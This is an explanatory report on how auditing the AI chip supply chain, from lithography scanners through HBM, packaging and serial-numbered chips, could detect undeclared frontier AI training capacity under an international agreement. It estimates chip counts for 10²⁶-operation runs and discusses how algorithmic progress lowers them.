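# Auditing the chip supply chain to detect undeclared AI training capacity

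## How AI chips are made and what an audit would look for

Auditing the chip supply chain is a proposed way to detect whether a company or state has secretly assembled the hardware to train an advanced AI model. Auditors would follow specialised chips, and the machines that make them, from the factory to the data centre, and compare the number of chips that exist with the number their owners have declared. The audit would support an international agreement that limits or regulates the training of the most capable models. No agreement in force requires such an audit, so the evidence on whether it could work comes from design proposals, chip counts by outside researchers, and the enforcement of national export controls.

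Auditors would look for frontier-scale training capacity, meaning enough advanced chips that can be used together for long enough to train a model near the current frontier. An AI chip here is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Most proposals leave out gaming graphics cards, which do similar arithmetic but exchange data with one another more slowly.

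### Why training takes many chips

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in thousands or millions of small steps. A large model's weights don't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split them across many. After each step, the chips exchange results so that the next step starts from up-to-date values. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described the usual arrangement as hundreds or thousands of chips, joined by fast links, running together for weeks or months. Frontier projects now use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware.

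Epoch AI estimates that using more chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into a model. It attributes about 33% to longer runs and about 27% to better chips. These estimates appear in *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Longer runs are the reason to include time in the definition of capacity, because a developer with half the chips can do roughly the same arithmetic in twice the time.

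Chips are much easier to track than the other ingredients of a model, because anyone can copy code or a dataset in moments, but a chip can be in only one place. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars (Nvidia's H100 launched at $34,000 in 2022) and, by Epoch AI's figures, draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a large number of them need a building with substantial power and cooling.

An auditor who counts an owner's chips learns what the owner could train, but needs other tools, such as activity logs on the chips, to learn what the owner did train. As Shavit pointed out, a harmful model and a beneficial one need the same hardware, and the two training runs differ at most in code and data. Finding the chips early also matters, because once a banned run has finished, its owner can copy the weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware.

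### From machine to cluster

The AI chip supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment, the machines that pattern, deposit, etch, measure and test material on silicon wafers. A fab, the factory that houses these machines, costs $10–20 billion, and the equipment makes up 70–80% of that, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Single machines cost from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million. Lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on the wafer, are among the most expensive. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Machines this expensive and large (an EUV scanner can weigh 165 tons) leave extensive records of orders, export licences, deliveries and servicing.

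Inside the fab, a wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines. A saw then cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. The share of dies that work is the yield. Most designers of AI chips own no fab. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all of their AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC took 72.5% of all foundry revenue, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover every kind of chip, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. In 2023, Shavit put the number of plants making chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the generations that suit efficient AI training, at fewer than two dozen worldwide.

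A fab keeps records of the wafers it starts and finishes, the materials it buys and the dies that pass its tests. An auditor would learn fairly little about AI from TSMC's wafer counts alone, because advanced fabs also make processors for phones and other devices. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12% of advanced logic dies, the ones that do the calculating. The same four took over 90%, by value, of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main form of advanced packaging, so an auditor who wants to single out AI chips would do better to look at memory and packaging.

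High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Three companies supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to the rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix's share was down from 64% a year earlier, but no fourth firm had entered the table. CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built, could become the fourth. Its share of the DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% over the same year. Auditors could check the count of dies against deliveries of HBM to packaging plants.

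Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM into one working part. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI identifies this step as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging is now becoming less concentrated at TSMC. UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, a Taiwanese news report, cites analysts who expect TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. They expect rivals such as ASE and Amkor to reach the equivalent of 110,000 by then. If they are right, an audit that covered only TSMC at the end of 2028 would miss about three wafers in ten, and more once Intel's competing process is counted.

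The packaged part is the finished AI chip. It often carries a serial number that inspectors can read electronically or on the chip itself, so from this point auditors can track individual chips instead of quantities. Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity.

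Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, alongside ordinary processors that direct the work, and data-centre operators link the servers into a cluster with a fast network. Far more firms can do this than can do the earlier steps. Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro all build AI servers, and anybody with enough money, power and cooling can install them. An auditor would have to rely on scattered invoices, customs declarations and grid connections and, for large sites, satellite images of the buildings.

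The supply chain is thus narrow near the start and wide at the end, and this is the main argument for beginning an audit upstream. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres, partly because many data centres do not train AI and partly because the bottlenecks in chip production are easier to secure. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favours an international agreement to halt or limit AI development.)

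China has a separate chain, which developed after US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count, while IAPS expects China's domestic output in 2026 to be only 1–2% of what US companies produce. Part of the gap may arise because the figures cover different years and because a count of units gives weak and strong chips equal weight. The chain is small by either measure, but an audit that left it out would leave China with an unaudited source of chips.

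### What auditors would have to establish

The proposal to verify AI agreements by auditing this chain goes back to two closely related papers from 2023. Shavit, at Harvard, suggested that AI chips should log occasional traces of the training they perform, and that inspectors should then check a random sample of chips, which could be small. By Shavit's calculation, if an owner had 100,000 H100s, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) within 30 days of its end.

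But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. If the owner had secretly bought another 20,000, sampling from the list would never find them. Shavit therefore proposed monitoring the supply chain. Every party that held a wafer, die or chip would be accountable for it, and a record of successive holders, called the chain of custody, would let auditors trace a loss to the last holder. At the end of the chain, a chip-owner directory would link each chip's unique identifier to its current owner and location. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in more detail how inspectors might check such records.

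Outsiders can already estimate how many AI chips factories have made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives estimates by designer, model and period. Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts usually convert unit counts into H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. For example, the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

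Nobody registered the older chips, but fast growth in sales makes this gap less serious. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate like that, about 60% of all capacity ever sold is less than a year old at any time (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6), so auditors who started late would have most of the stock on record fairly soon. The unregistered chips could still add up to a large amount of computing power.

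Existing records are less informative about who owns the chips and which buildings they are in. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These are national figures, so to find specific buildings auditors would need the directory. They would also need to test it, either by visiting or by location verification, which usually estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signed message from a known server. MIRI cautions that a well-resourced owner could extract the private key from a current chip and use it to fake the answer.

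Neither number shows whether somebody has gathered enough chips for frontier training, which depends on who controls the chips and how they are connected. Chips spread in small batches across hundreds of universities are less suited to it than the same chips on one fast network. But the size of a site is an unreliable guide. Shavit raised the possibility that a government could make several firms each contribute a small fraction of their chips to one run. MIRI expects that close monitoring of large data centres would push cheaters towards distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across several sites.

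### Declared and undeclared chips

Checking a party's declarations differs from searching for anything it left out. Baker took this distinction from nuclear inspection, where a system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

An inspector in a server room needs different checks to find missing chips and undeclared ones. To detect diversion, the moving of a chip away from its declared owner, place or use, the inspector can pick a serial number from the declared list and ask to see the chip. If the chip has been diverted, the operator will have nothing to show. This check cannot find a surplus chip, which has no entry on the list. To find surplus chips, the inspector has to count every chip in the room, choose some from the racks and look up their serial numbers on the list. Baker treats these as two separate kinds of inspection and adds checks of the building's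 layout in case surplus chips are behind a wall.

Besides checking declared sites, auditors could try to catch chips on their way to undeclared ones, which means watching every route they might take. A declared fab might under-report its output or run an undeclared machine, or somebody might build a secret fab. Chips might also disappear from a data centre or a lorry, or an owner might report them as destroyed and keep them. Baker's countermeasures for the fab include putting instruments on its machines, monitoring its purchases, and continuously checking what enters and leaves. When chips are destroyed, an inspector would watch.

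The alternative is to find the chips after they have arrived. Satellite images, purchases of data-centre equipment and tips from insiders could all point to a site, and a short-notice inspection could then check whether the chips are there. Baker counted at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared locations and tentatively judged the whole system highly reliable. That judgement is based on how similar methods performed in nuclear arms control, since nobody has tried them together on chips, and it assumes that states grant extensive access.

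Once auditors know how many chips the factories made and have confirmed the declared ones, they can subtract to find how many are unaccounted for. They then know roughly how much there is to search for, even before they have a suspect building. Auditors who start a search for secret sites from satellite images alone lack this estimate.

### The nearest equivalent today

No states check each other's chips in this way. They do have national export controls, chiefly those that the United States and its allies apply to chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. According to IAPS, the US equipment controls overlap, with some covering particular items, such as EUV scanners, and others covering particular buyers, such as Huawei, or particular uses, such as making advanced AI chips. Another rule extends US licensing to equipment that foreign firms make with US technology. Japan and the Netherlands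 have their own controls.

Export controls aim to keep goods from reaching a country. Verification would apply when both sides already have chips, are allowed to keep them, and want proof that the other is observing an agreed limit. Shavit thought that a reliable way to verify permitted uses in China might make it possible to prevent or reverse some restrictions.

The difference in aim affects what the records contain. US controls apply to goods that go abroad, so they don't record the chips that American companies install in the United States, where most AI computing power is and where a Chinese auditor would most want to look. Access is also one-sided. US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect a site in China, and those authorities have little reason to help enforce a policy directed against them. The US government can also change the rules on its own. It tightened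 the chip controls in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year.

Export enforcement is still the most likely foundation for an audit, and Shavit saw monitoring chip ownership as a natural extension of it. But enforcement needs to improve a lot. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power.

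## How many chips a frontier training run needs

Whether 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a lot depends on how many chips it takes to train a frontier model. A short formula gives the number:

N = F / (a × u × T)

N is the number of chips, F is the total number of operations in the training run, a is the number of operations one chip can do per second, u is the utilisation, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down during the run.

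A common value for F is 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Suppose each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and runs at 40% utilisation. It then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a 100-day run needs about 29,000 chips. The 40% is an assumption. At 30%, the run would need 39,000 chips, and at 50%, 23,000.

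Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put global AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, so the run would occupy about one in 700 of them for 100 days. The smuggled chips would be enough for 22 such runs at once if a single developer controlled them all.

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. The run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips for 100 days or about 7,900 chips for a year. At around 1,000 watts per chip, the smaller cluster would draw 8 megawatts instead of 29, so the site would be less conspicuous, and auditors who looked only for clusters of 29,000 chips would miss it. But inspectors and informants would have a year to find the site instead of about three months.

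### Better algorithms lower the number

The value of F varies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that some of these models set new performance records. By the formula, fewer than 29,000 H100s could have trained any of them in 100 days.

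Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. It told a writer, whose note Willison (2025) posted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If so, other developers may need more operations for the same result.

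How fast does F fall? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They first combined the scores into a single capability number, C, for each model. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the amount of capability that extra operations buy and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family Meta had used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same while b rises by that much, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means that F falls by a factor of about six.

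At that rate, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 4,800 after one year and 800 after two, again for a 100-day run. The central estimate is very uncertain, and small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly:

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 4-fold (estimate from LLaMA 2) | 7,200 | 1,800 |
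| 6-fold (central estimate) | 4,800 | 800 |
| 9-fold (models with the best algorithms) | 3,200 | 360 |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 580 | 12 |

 

The last row deserves the least weight, because the 50-fold figure comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, which had an unusually low k. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low value and trust that estimate less than the other two. The nine-fold row may suit an audit better than the central one, because a violator would presumably use the best algorithms available.

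The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical review, notes that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over its predecessor grows with model size. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed that gains are equal at every scale. If small runs gain less, the figure of 800 chips is too low.

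Other evidence suggests that the central estimate of the number of chips is too high. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model and so benefit from some of the compute used to train it. Their data also end in 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Extra compute can contribute to that speedup, so the figure does not measure efficiency. But if the yearly rise in b had also doubled, the operations needed would fall 36-fold a year, and 800 chips would be enough after one year instead of two.

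Faster chips lower the number further. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. If chips became twice as fast in the same year that F fell sixfold, the developer would need 2,400 chips instead of 29,000. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for the faster chips but not for the better algorithms.

Fast progress also limits how long a training run should last. If F falls sixfold a year and a developer with 7,900 chips can't change methods during a run, the developer would do better to wait about four months and then train with improved methods for under seven months. The model would be ready six weeks sooner than if the run had started at once. At this rate, no run longer than about 200 days makes sense (the exact limit is 1/ln 6 of a year). Auditors therefore have little reason to expect runs of several years,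 but a developer who has a modest number of chips and waits for better methods is of some concern.

### A fixed capability or a moving frontier

The table applies to a developer trying to reach a fixed capability, the level that 10²⁶ operations could achieve at the start. An agreement might instead aim to stop anyone from secretly matching or overtaking the best declared models. Better algorithms help a secret developer much less in catching up with those models, because the leading developers can use them too. Barnett (2025), at MIRI, describes more compute and more efficient algorithms as two ways to increase capability, and a leading developer can use both at once.

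The equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the lead that more compute provides. With the same algorithms, ten times as many operations raise C by 0.39 (k × ln 10). The frontier has been rising by 0.55 a year, so this equals about eight months of progress. A secret project that an audit missed would therefore be about eight months behind the leader if it had a tenth of the leader's compute, and only two and a half months behind if it had half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect.

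Staying at the frontier has also taken more operations each year. Algorithms accounted for about 0.3 of the yearly rise of 0.55. The remaining 0.25 implies that developers used four or five times as many operations each year as the year before. At fourfold annual growth, a developer who needed 29,000 H100-equivalents at the start would need about 116,000 after one year and 460,000 after two.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to doubt that projection. If Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, at least some leading runs have stopped growing at the earlier rate, and the number of chips needed to match them may be roughly flat. A flat number is still much easier to audit than one that falls sixfold a year. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with sales, then after two years 29,000 H100-equivalents would be about one in 4,300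 of the total, while the 800 needed for the fixed capability would be one in 155,000. An audit aimed at the moving frontier should therefore remain useful for longer than one aimed at a fixed capability.

This argument assumes that the frontier keeps advancing. Under an agreement to halt development, those who comply would stay at today's capability, and a violator could take the lead with a slightly more capable model. Training that model would take fewer chips every year that algorithms improved. A halt might slow those improvements, since research on algorithms also takes chips, but its supporters would probably have to restrict that research too or accept that auditors must find smaller and smaller clusters.

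Lawmakers who set thresholds in operations have the same problem. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for California's law. Since June 2026, he said, it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. At 10²⁵ operations, the formula gives 2,900 chips for a 100-day run, or 790 for a year-long run.

### Other uses of the same chips

A developer also needs chips for work before and after the main run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log their chip-hours, convert them into H100-equivalents and publish how they divide them among different uses. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research and development that improves capabilities and 19% for serving customers, while 7% sits idle and smaller shares go to other work. Anthropic's *Measurements for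 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers allocate compute.

Research experiments raise the number of chips a project needs. If experiments took twice as many operations as the final run, the total would be 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and finishing everything in 100 days would take 87,000 chips. A project that follows the leaders can skip some of these experiments. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers a few months behind can adopt efficiency gains that American developers have already proven. The 29,000 chips for the final run alone are therefore closer to a minimum for a developer using known methods than to the needs of a laboratory that has to develop its own.

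Reinforcement learning makes F harder to define. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code. The second stage can add a lot of capability. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan compared Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi judges that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, although pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

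A limit that covered only pretraining would miss much of what makes a model capable. A developer could also start from a model with published weights and use all its own chips for reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrated on pretraining in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* but expected that agreements might later have to cover post-training.

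Reinforcement learning also needs a different arrangement of chips. The model must attempt each task many times, and generating these attempts is inference, which means running an existing model. Shavit noted that inference needs far less communication between chips than training does. Chips with links too slow for pretraining could therefore still do much of the work in reinforcement learning.

Serving customers is also inference. An owner with 100,000 declared chips could move 29,000 of them from serving customers to a training run without buying more, and auditors who only counted chips would not notice.

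### Which chips count

The formula works for any processor, so a register needs a rule for which ones to count. Gaming cards are the largest group in dispute. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That annual output is about five times the total number of AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. A register that included gaming cards would be enormous and would cover ordinary people's private computers, which Shavit wanted to avoid.

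The case for excluding gaming cards is that a large run would need so many of them. Suppose a gaming card has a quarter of the H100's speed and a quarter of its utilisation. A developer would then need 16 times as many, or about 460,000 cards for the 100-day run. That would be a very conspicuous purchase for one buyer, though it would be less than half a percent of a year's production. The exclusion becomes harder to defend as F falls. If F fell sixfold in a year, the same capability would then take about 77,000 cards.

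Scher and Thiergart suggest separating AI chips from other chips, as US export controls do, and perhaps exempting data centres that have only a few AI chips. They warn that the threshold for exemption would have to be low, because distributed training could combine sites with around 5,000 chips each. Six such sites would have enough chips to complete the 10²⁶ run in 100 days, if the developer could split the work without losing much efficiency.

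Whether a chip counts could also depend on its connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training, so auditors could treat such groups as unable to join a large training run. But the attempts that a model produces during reinforcement learning are mostly text, so these groups could still contribute to that stage.

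Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use to convert each type of chip into H100-equivalents. These ratios depend on whether chips are compared on 8-bit or 16-bit operations, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and that multiple differs for other chips. A ratio based only on speed would also ignore memory and the links between chips, which affect how much of that speed a training run can use.

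Chips outside the definition and older unregistered chips limit what auditors can rule out. Shavit described this limit as a lower bound on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect. For example, a developer with 5,000 unregistered H100s would need about 580 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If training became six times as efficient over a year, the developer could then reach the same capability in about 96 days.

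## Tracking chipmaking equipment

There are far fewer chipmaking machines than chips. ASML sold 418 lithography systems worldwide in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, while designers ship AI chips by the million. Baker therefore outlined an agreement under which states would declare the location, specifications and identifier of every advanced AI chip and every machine that makes such chips.

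A register of chipmaking equipment would show auditors which fabs exist, and the number of scanners in a fab would put an upper limit on its output. ASML, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives as an example, is the obvious place to start because it has about 83% of the lithography market. Nikon and Canon have most of the rest.

### The records a machine leaves

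The first record of a machine is its sale, since the manufacturer gives each machine a serial number and knows who bought it. The House committee asked ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for their sales records, and all five cooperated. Together they account for an estimated 80–85% of the world market. By the end of its 11-month investigation, the committee could calculate China's share of ASML's sales by type of machine and compare each company's 30 largest Chinese customers. It took the companies' figures as given. An auditor would also want the buyers' records, to check them against the manufacturers'.

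Export licences also record the seller's stated reason for a shipment and the intended user. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 US licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The government approved 110 and denied 22. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. A licence shows that a shipment was allowed, but not that it arrived. It may not identify the fab either, since a second toolmaker usually listed many SMIC affiliates on one application. Many sales need no US licence. McGuire (2025) told Congress that key allies are exempt from the US rules on foreign-made equipment, so US records omit most Dutch and Japanese sales.

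Customs entries are a useful check because the exporter and the importer each file one. Auditors would need them from every country with a toolmaker's factory. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes an etching chamber that Lam Research could not export to China from its American factories but could legally supply from Malaysia. US export data would miss that sale, but Malaysian and Chinese data should show it. Customs entries don't track a machine past its delivery address, which may be a warehouse, and they omit machines that stay in the country where they were built.

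A scanner must be assembled and very precisely aligned on site, so the maker's engineers go into the fab and learn which building the scanner is in and when it started work. At present they report to their employer. The House committee wants US regulators to make more use of this access. It proposes that toolmakers sell only to final users, notify the government of exports, inspect fabs routinely and fit suitable machines with location trackers.

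Records of spare parts and servicing are more useful to an auditor than records of the original sale, because they show that a machine is still running. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the immersion DUV scanners in Chinese fabs need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. If a machine on the register went a year without a visit, auditors could ask whether it had broken down, been moved, or been serviced by someone else. Some parts wear out with use, so large orders for them could also show that a fab was running more machines than it had declared.

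Engineers outside ASML can also work on its machines. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited a *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs had used second-hand parts and engineers from other firms to upgrade older ASML machines enough to make advanced phone and AI chips. ASML's service records would not include these upgrades.

The last record is telemetry, the data a machine logs as it runs. A scanner's control software logs the wafers it processes, so auditors could use the logs to count exposures directly. They could also infer what kind of chip the fab was making, because repeated, tightly aligned exposures of the same layer are typical of advanced processes (and of some memory). Fabs regard these data as trade secrets. If an owner refused to share them, or shared data that looked unreliable, auditors could instead use Baker's instruments, attached to the machines or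 their power supply.

### From scanners to wafers

A fab builds a chip in layers, and a scanner prints the pattern for each one. EUV scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, are best suited to the finest patterns. The most capable DUV scanners, called immersion scanners, use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can't print the densest layers of an AI chip in one exposure, but the fab can split a dense pattern into two, three or four sparser ones and print them one after another in the same layer. SMIC had no EUV machines and used this method, called multi-patterning, to make the 7-nanometre-generation chips it was selling in 2022.

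Multi-patterning is slow and wasteful. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's next, 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. A state that badly wanted AI chips might accept those costs and yields, though a commercial foundry would have little reason to.

The extra exposures matter to an auditor because they use up scanner time. The most wafers that a fab can finish in a month is:

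wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × uptime × 730 / exposures per wafer

Suppose one scanner exposes 250 wafers an hour, has an uptime of 70% (the share of hours in which it is working), and has to expose each wafer 40 times. In an average month of 730 hours, it makes 127,750 exposures, enough for about 3,200 finished wafers.

The rates in this example are fairly cautious. The American Enterprise Institute puts the speed of ASML's NXT:1980 series, the immersion scanners that China has mostly been buying, at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. It gives a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year, based on 275 an hour without any breaks. The scanner in the example makes about 1.5 million.

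The number of exposures is harder to pin down. By the institute's account, a 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four DUV exposures each. If the fab reserves its immersion scanners for those dozen layers and prints the others on cheaper machines, each wafer takes 24 to 48 immersion exposures. If the immersion scanners print everything, it takes 92 to 116. With the same speed and uptime as in the example, the results are:

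| Work done on immersion scanners | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per scanner per month |
|---|---|---|
| Critical layers only, two exposures each | 24 | 5,300 |
| Illustrative example | 40 | 3,200 |
| Critical layers only, four exposures each | 48 | 2,700 |
| All layers, critical ones twice | 92 | 1,400 |
| All layers, critical ones four times | 116 | 1,100 |

 

To get a safe upper limit, an auditor would use the figures that allow the most output. At 330 wafers an hour, with no downtime and 24 exposures per wafer, one scanner could handle about 10,000 wafers a month, three times as many as in the example. Etching, deposition and measuring machines also limit output, so auditors could write a similar formula for each and take the lowest result as the fab's limit.

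The institute estimated that the 90 or so immersion scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. This is consistent with the rates in the example, which give about 3.4 million wafers a year for 90 scanners. At 116 exposures per wafer, the figure drops to 1.2 million, so the estimate depends on other machines handling most of the less critical layers.

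Either number is far more than China needs for AI chips. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. If a wafer yields only 20 working dies, that is 80,000 wafers, about a year's work for two of the example's scanners. Most of China's scanners make other products, such as memory and chips for cars and phones. AI chip output also has other limits, and the House committee's 2025 report identifies the supply of HBM as a key one. A scanner count therefore gives a valid but very loose upper limit on AI chip production.

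By the same arithmetic, one missing scanner like the one in the example could, in less than a month, pattern enough wafers to supply the chips for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. The run would take 29,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which have two logic dies each and are roughly comparable to H100s. At 20 working dies per wafer, that is 2,900 wafers. A scanner can't make chips without the rest of a fab, but auditors can't dismiss a handful of missing scanners as they might a handful of missing chips.

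### Why the address does not settle the use

The scanners that make 7-nanometre AI chips also make 28-nanometre chips for cars and household electronics. The US has tried to separate the two uses by restricting sales to particular fabs. For instance, selling ASML's NXT:1980i to certain advanced fabs required a licence, while other Chinese fabs could buy it without one. Chinese orders for the model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

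Patel and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that chipmaking machines serve only the permitted facilities they were sold to. A bridge with an automatic overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs. One building is on the US government's Entity List of restricted buyers, and the other could import most equipment on the grounds that it made only older types of chip. SMIC could print a wafer's ordinary layers in one building and its critical layers in the other, and every machine would still be at its declared address. In Shenzhen, a company that was not on the list was building its cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced chips.

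Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that they cannot control how a machine is used after it arrives. This is a little too strong for an audit, because inspectors with regular access could examine wafers in progress or the patterned plates (masks) that a scanner prints from, which export officials cannot routinely do. Still, a register should cover every scanner that could make AI chips, whatever its owner says it makes. The American Enterprise Institute suggests technical criteria that could be used to identify these scanners, such as wavelength, lens aperture, immersion, and how accurately a machine aligns one exposure with the next.

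### What the records show about China

The House committee's data are the best public test of how much auditors can learn from suppliers' records. They show that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in the 2024 financial year, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. But the total is a poor guide to chipmaking capacity because it combines spending on repairs, cheap new machines and expensive new machines.

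Unit sales are more informative. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Across all ASML lithography systems, including older dry machines that work without the film of water, China's share of 2024 sales was 59%, or about 247 systems.

The total stock is less certain. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, December 2026) cites one estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) mentions more than 300 ASML systems. Both figures probably leave out dry machines, because otherwise neither would fit with the 247 deliveries in 2024 alone. ASML could determine the total from its own records, but outsiders cannot yet say how many scanners China has or where each one is.

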